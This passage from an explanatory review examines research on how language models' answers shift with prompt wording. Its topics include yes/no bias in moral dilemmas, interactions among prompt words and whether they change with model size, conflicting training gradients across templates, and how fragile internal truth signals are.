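Llama-3.3-70B was the least affected of the five models in all four tasks. For the changes that Li, Papay and Klinger expected people to ignore, its average distance was about half that of Llama-3.1-8B in three tasks (for example, 0.06 compared with 0.12 for offensiveness) and slightly smaller in the fourth. This is fairly good evidence that size helps, although the two models come from different releases. A model that gives the same label nearly every time will also tend to have smaller distances, because its samples have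 less random variation.

However, the smaller Llama was generally closer to the distribution of people's answers. A model whose answers rarely change is not necessarily the best choice for researchers who use it in place of survey respondents. If people's answers shift when the labels change, the model's should too.

Comparing models with people helps show when sensitivity is a defect. New labels change the decision, so different answers are reasonable. Capital letters don't change the decision, and people ignored them, so the models' shift looks like a flaw. But human behaviour is only a rough guide, because people can make a similar mistake by responding to a reversal in the order of the labels, which doesn't change the question either. A stricter test is to check whether two answers contradict each other, which doesn't require a correct answer or a human comparison.

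### Dilemmas in which "no" can mean either choice

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, applied this kind of test to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and compared the models with 285 people in the United States. They reworded the final question so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the design with an important call that you are on when your roommate has a serious problem:

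| Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the call to help? | Helping | Staying on the call |
| Do you stay on the call rather than help? | Staying on the call | Helping |

Anyone with a settled view should give opposite answers to the two questions. Answering "no" to both means choosing to stay in one case and to help in the other. In everyday dilemmas modelled on a Reddit forum, reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. The models tended to answer "no".

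The models also favoured doing nothing. People chose to help others about half the time, whether helping required action or meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that benefits many people. The models also helped about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. This second bias is harder to call a defect, because many people think it matters morally whether harm comes from acting or from failing to act. A second study, with 474 new participants and rewritten dilemmas, again found that wording affected models much more than people, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

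Cheung and colleagues suspect that both biases come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The four models they tested come from three developers, so the comparison can't show whether size matters.

Reversing the question changes both the word the model must use and the verdict it must give. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, separated these two effects by comparing yes/no questions with versions that used the neutral labels A and B. In English, the yes/no format increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing.

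In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) broke the effect down further, using 20 dilemmas and ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The questions asked whether the model approved of or opposed a course of action. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and repeated the test with neutral labels. In the next table, −0.91 means a model chose the same course 91 percentage points less often when choosing it required answering "yes" rather than "no".

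| Model | Effect of reversing the question | Due to the word | Due to its position | Pull towards the affirmative verdict, neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models avoided the word "yes" and favoured whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6 Luna seems consistent in the usual test, which only reverses yes/no questions, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed.

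A small effect can also mean that the dilemmas were easy for the model. Huang describes the chance of choosing an option as

σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. θ is the strength of the model's preference for the option, *m* is the push from the wording (positive for one wording, negative for the other), and *s* is small when the model decides firmly. Take *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2. If the model has no preference (θ = 0), the two wordings give probabilities of 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. If it has a strong preference (θ = 0.8), they give 99% and 95%. The push is the same in both cases, so a test made up of one-sided dilemmas would make the model look robust.

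Bias did not consistently rise or fall with size or release date among the models Huang tested. The developers don't publish these models' sizes, so this is only weak evidence about scale. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.70, but in GPT-5.6 Luna the overall effect of reversing the question barely changed. A more reliable remedy was to let a model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. Two classifiers from different developers agreed on 99.3% of replies, and the decisions largely matched the preferences the tested models had expressed in separate ratings.

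### A case where rewording made little difference

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) found no clear effect of paraphrasing. The study tested whether models protect a person or animal in little danger before an object that is about to be damaged. In one prompt, rain starts to fall on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour, and the model must decide which to move under cover first.

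Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased 285 such prompts, keeping the facts and the order of the two options. Two other models checked the paraphrases and accepted 262. The researchers inspected 50 and found no change of meaning. Four models then answered each paraphrase four times. The table shows how often they put the person or animal first.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points | 95% interval |
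|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.0 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

Every interval includes zero, so the experiment found no statistically reliable shift. It doesn't rule one out, especially for Jev, whose true change could be a fall of more than 20 points. The intervals are wide because the prompts are variations on only 34 basic situations. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the averages. Li, Chen and colleagues caution that other rewordings might have an effect.

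The result is compatible with the large effects in the yes/no dilemmas. The paraphrases never changed which answer stood for which choice, and three of the four models replied in free text, the format that worked well for Huang. Jev, which returns a choice without any text, received neutral labels in a balanced order.

The paraphrase check didn't compare different sizes of one model, but another part of the study did. Li, Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning that gave living beings priority over property. Compared with a neutral sentence, it raised the rate at which Qwen3.5 chose the person or animal by 28.5 points at 4B, 19.1 at 9B and 28.4 at 27B, with no trend by size. The inserted sentence gives a moral reason, so changing an answer because of it is not a defect in the way that changing one because of capital letters is.

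## Whether larger models combine words in more complex ways

A word can also affect a model's answer by changing another word's effect. Malmqvist claims that this happens more in larger models. According to the paper, adjectives in a prompt strengthen, weaken or reverse one another's effects in gpt-4o-mini, while the smaller phi-3 responds more literally. Malmqvist concludes that larger models interpret prompts in more sophisticated but less predictable ways. If that is right, we will learn less about real prompts from testing single words as models grow.

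### Two helpful words that do harm together

Suppose two adjectives, *a* and *b*, change a model's accuracy like this:

| Adjectives in the prompt | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| *a* only | +1 point |
| *b* only | +1 point |
| Both | −3 points |

If the effects simply added up, both words together would gain 2 points. The real result is 5 points lower, and this difference is the interaction:

interaction = *v*(*a*, *b*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(none) = −3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −5.

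An ordinary Shapley value does not show the interaction between *a* and *b*. Adding *a* gains 1 point on the bare prompt but loses 4 when *b* is already there, so the Shapley value of *a* is −1.5. A word that loses 1.5 points whatever else is in the prompt would have the same value.

Malmqvist therefore uses conditional Shapley values, which keep one word in every prompt. With *b* fixed, the score of any combination *S* of the other words becomes

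*v_b*(*S*) = *v*(*S* + *b*) − *v*(*b*).

In the example, only *a* is left to add, so its conditional value is −3 − 1 = −4. Malmqvist's method compares this with the ordinary value of −1.5. The gap of −2.5 is only half the interaction, because the ordinary value already includes prompts that contain *b*. Comparing *a*'s value in prompts with *b* (−4) to its value in prompts without *b* (+1) would give the full −5.

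For each model, Malmqvist fixed each of the five most influential adjectives in turn and, for each question, sampled 100 combinations of the other four. Those four words have only 16 possible combinations, so the sample can cover them well. The experiment should have produced 20 conditional values per model, or 100 across all the models.

### Missing values and a different kind of evidence

The paper reports none of these values. For this experiment, its appendix gives only the script's name and the command to run it. Readers can't check how strong the interactions were, which words they involved or whether they were weaker in phi-3.

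The main text relies instead on correlations across questions. In o3 and gpt-4o-mini, "academic" tended to help on the questions where "active" and "plain" hurt. That isn't an interaction, because the words' effects may still add up when they are used together. Suppose "academic" raises scores by 2 points on law questions and lowers them by 2 on biology questions, while "plain" does the opposite. Their effects have a correlation of −1, but may still add up to zero in both subjects. Two words could also have an interaction of −5 on every question and no correlation, if each word's effect is the same on every question.

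The regression itself can create such correlations. The clean-up script targets estimates above 1,000, which may come in pairs, with a huge positive value for one word and a huge negative value for another that nearly always appeared with it. A few such pairs would make two unrelated words look like opposites. If o3 and gpt-4o-mini received the same combinations of words, the same false opposites could appear in both models' results.

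Malmqvist also reports that advanced models are up to ten times as sensitive to adjectives as smaller open ones, and that almost no adjective reliably affects phi-3. But in the follow-up, five adjectives in their original position changed phi-3's accuracy by an average of 4.1 points each, compared with 0.6 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.1 for o3. The OpenAI models could still have strong interactions, because gains and losses cancel in these averages, but only the conditional values could show them.

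Calling gpt-4o-mini a "larger" model is also an assumption, because OpenAI has not published its size. Comparing two sizes of Llama 3 would have been fairer. Malmqvist ran both on ARC-Challenge but reports no interactions for either.

Even if models really differ in how strongly two words interact, they might not interpret the words differently. Suppose each of two style words independently turns 30% of a model's right answers wrong. A model that starts at 80% accuracy falls to 56% with one word and to 39.2% with both. If the two 24-point losses simply added up, it would fall to 32%, so the interaction is +7.2 points. For a model that starts at 40% and reacts to the words in the same way, the interaction is only +3.6 points. The stronger model seems to combine the words in a more complex way because it had more right answers to lose.

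### Interactions among the words of a question

Qin and colleagues measured interactions in open models of known size. They hid words in a multiple-choice question and its options by replacing them with a placeholder, and recorded the log-odds of the right answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. Unlike accuracy, log-odds have no upper or lower limit. The interaction among a set of words *S* is

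*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*S′*|) × *v*(*S′*).

The sum runs over every subset *S′* of *S*, including the empty one, and *v*(*S′*) is the log-odds when only the words in *S′* are visible. For two words, this is the same formula as before. One of the paper's examples is "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, although neither word means that alone.

They then changed the formatting around the question and recalculated the interactions. In the question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" barely altered the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" (0.62 to 0.61), but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

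To score a model, Qin and colleagues take every interaction that is strong under at least one of two templates, calculate

|*I* − *I′*| / [(|*I*| + |*I′*|) / 2],

and average the results. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" scores 0.03. The one among four words scores 2, the maximum, as does any interaction that changes sign, however weak it is on one side.

The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even 1.27 is high, because a model would get that score if every strong interaction became about 4.5 times stronger or weaker. Most strong interactions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same.

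| Series | Scores by size (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, instruction-trained | 0.5B: 1.68, 7B: 1.57, 72B: 1.27 |
| Llama-2, chat | 7B: 1.69, 13B: 1.54, 70B: 1.43 |
| Qwen3, instruction-trained | 0.6B: 1.67, 4B: 1.48, 8B: 1.50, 32B: 1.41 |
| OLMo-2, instruction-trained | 1B: 1.74, 7B: 1.63, 13B: 1.63, 32B: 1.62 |
| OLMo, base | 1B: 1.63, 7B: 1.70 |

Qin and colleagues say that larger models within a series are systematically less sensitive to prompt changes. This holds for Qwen2.5 and Llama-2, but OLMo-2's sensitivity hardly changed between 7B and 32B, and the larger of the two base OLMo models was less stable. The trend with size also appeared when they paraphrased or reordered open-ended requests, so it isn't limited to changes in capitalization and colons.

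These results are evidence against the idea that larger models respond less predictably to a prompt. They don't test whether larger models combine words in more complex ways, because the score measures only how much the interactions change, not how strong they are or how many words they involve.

In a further analysis, Qin and colleagues found that interactions among up to a third of the words were the most stable, and those among more than two thirds were the least stable. They conclude that scale reduces sensitivity mainly by stabilising simple interactions, while complex ones remain unstable.

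Some of the instability in complex interactions may come from how they are calculated. Calculating an interaction among *k* words involves adding and subtracting 2^*k* outputs. If a new template shifts each output slightly and independently, the typical shift in the interaction is 2^(*k*/2) times the shift in a single output, or twice as large for two words and 16 times for eight. The full method also includes a fitting step that separates two types of interaction, which may limit this effect.

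It's also uncertain how closely these interactions describe what happens inside a model. Qin and colleagues prove that the interactions always add up to the model's exact output, but this is true of any function of the visible words. Their finding that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce the output is better evidence. But measuring interactions requires hiding words, and a question with half its words hidden is unlike most of what a model saw in training.

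The same data could test Malmqvist's claim more directly. For each model size, researchers could calculate what share of the total interaction strength comes from large sets of words. If that share grew with model size within a family, larger models would be combining words in more complex ways.

### When the best wording depends on the question

Wording can also interact with the question, so that a template helps on one question and hurts on the next. Sadrieh's figure of 54%, the part of the gap between wordings that dataset scores hide, is an average of

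interaction share = 1 − (gap between best and worst template for the dataset) / (average gap for single questions).

Suppose a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with template A and only the second with template B. The gap between the best and worst template is 100 points on each question, but both templates score 50% overall, so the interaction share is 100%. If the model instead answers both questions correctly with A and neither with B, the share is zero.

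The average covers four models and 11 tasks. The table shows it by model, along with three of the tasks.

| Task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tasks | 57% | 53% | 66% | 41% |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | 80% | 78% | 93% | 51% |
| StoryCloze (choosing the end of a story) | 44% | 71% | 75% | 29% |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 21% | 7% | 18% | 15% |

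On average, the share did not grow with model size. In Llama it rose on four tasks, fell on six and stayed the same on one. In Qwen it fell on ten of the 11 tasks, but Sadrieh advises caution about Qwen 8B, whose output layer did not change during training. The small and large models were trained differently, which also affects this comparison.

A model can have a high share because it guesses, rather than because it interprets each combination of template and question in a complex way. If a model guesses, the template that happens to work will differ from question to question, while all the templates score about the same overall, so the share would be close to 100%. The share was highest on WiC and on ANLI, a set of reasoning tasks that people wrote to fool language models. Guessing explains that pattern at least as well as complex interpretation does.

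### Training updates that pull in different directions

Sadrieh also looked for a cause in how models learn from several wordings at once. During training, each batch of examples produces a gradient, which determines how much each parameter should change and in which direction. Sadrieh put the same examples into different templates and compared their gradients.

| Measure | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
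| Parameters that at least two templates pushed in opposite directions | 57.2% | 63% |
| Size lost when the gradients were averaged | 19.7% | 17.5% |
| Average similarity of two gradients (1 = same direction, 0 = unrelated) | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The effect of one wording partly cancels the effect of another. This conflict was strongest in the first layers. Sadrieh suggests that later layers depend less on the surface form of the prompt.

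The conflict is milder than the 57% suggests. If five templates pushed each parameter in random directions, all five would agree on only one parameter in 16, so about 94% of the parameters would show a conflict. The gradients agreed far more often than they would by chance, and averaging them preserved about four fifths of their size. The two models also look similar, although the 8B figures cover only the small set of parameters added for training.

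To test whether the conflicts matter, Sadrieh trained models with a method that keeps, for each parameter, only the updates in the majority direction. In the two small models, the method roughly halved the variation within questions that the model could solve under at least one template. It lowered accuracy in Llama 1B but not in Qwen 0.6B. In one of the six examples Sadrieh inspected, the model now gave the same wrong answer under every template.

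In the 8B models, the method lost its advantage over other ways of training. Sadrieh attributes this to training only a small set of added parameters, not to model size. The experiment is fairly good evidence that conflicting updates contribute to sensitivity in small models, but it doesn't show whether they matter less in larger ones.

### Internal signals of truth

Another possible explanation is that unfamiliar wording weakens the information a model has about whether a statement is true. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in ten open models from four families. They recorded the numbers each model uses to represent the last token of a statement, then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using only those numbers.

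The statements came from four datasets, including MMLU, where each statement combined a question with one of its possible answers. Haller and colleagues altered them with typing errors, extra punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and word order like that of the film character Yoda. They trained a new probe on each altered set, so a weaker result means that true and false statements had become harder to separate, not just that an old probe failed on new text.

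They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

A text has a perplexity of 10 if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of one in ten. In the OLMo models, whose training data is public, perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's phrases appeared in that data.

The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On simple factual statements in their original form, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. On all four datasets, scores fell as perplexity rose. On MMLU, the decline was about as steep for questions that the model normally answered correctly, so answering the standard wording correctly doesn't mean that the internal signal is robust.

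Unfamiliar text can't fully explain the weaker signal. Translation weakened the signal considerably without raising perplexity much, and negation had little effect on either. Subjects with more familiar text were not consistently more robust. The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to answer. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that many of their changes are unnatural, and they did not test ordinary paraphrases.

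The results conflict on whether larger models are more robust. With one type of probe, the signal declined fastest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested (a slope of −1.53), and slowest in Gemma-3 4B (−0.07). But when Haller and colleagues asked the Llama models directly whether each statement was true and compared the probabilities of the two answers, the larger models were slightly more robust.

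The 70B model's slope may be steep partly because unfamiliarity was measured by each model's own perplexity. Each slope compares the fall in the probe's score with the rise in that perplexity. Suppose the same typing errors lower the probe's score by 0.1 in two models, but raise perplexity by 40 in the small one and by 20 in the large one. On a common scale, the large model's slope is twice as steep, although the score fell by the same amount in both. A fairer comparison would report the fall in score for each type of change at each model size.

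Larger models also represent each token with more numbers, so a probe can more easily learn accidental patterns from a limited set of statements. The result for the 70B model is therefore weak evidence that scale makes knowledge more fragile.

### Interpretation, obedience or noise

If Malmqvist's missing values did show stronger interactions in larger models, those models might be combining the meanings of the words more fully. They might also just be following each style word more closely, or the values might be mostly noise.

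As with the word rankings, comparing two halves of the questions would show how much of a measured interaction is noise. This needs many questions, because an interaction combines four accuracy scores, each with its own error. If a model is equally likely to be right or wrong on a tenth of the questions, the interaction's typical error is about 1.9 points with 285 questions and about 0.5 points with 4,000.

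To test whether larger models follow the style instruction more closely, researchers would need to rate each reply's style as well as its correctness, using a scoring method that recognises a right answer in any form. If a larger model loses more accuracy only because its replies are more sarcastic, equally sarcastic replies from larger and smaller models should show the same loss. The difference in accuracy loss should also shrink if the prompt asks the model to choose its answer normally and use the style only in the explanation.

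Fuller interpretation makes a more specific prediction. "Sarcastic" and "mocking" ask for nearly the same thing, so the second word should add little to the first. "Sarcastic" and "vague" ask for different things, so both should have an effect. Suppose each of the three words costs 4 points on its own:

| Pair | If the model responds to each word separately | If the model combines their meanings |
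|---|---|---|
| "Sarcastic" and "mocking" | About −8 | About −4 |
| "Sarcastic" and "vague" | About −8 | About −8 |

Because the words have equal effects on their own, a floor or ceiling in accuracy should affect both pairs in the same way. Researchers would have to choose many such pairs in advance and test them on several sizes of one model family. The results would support Malmqvist's claim if the difference between the two kinds of pair grew with model size, but not if all interactions simply became larger.
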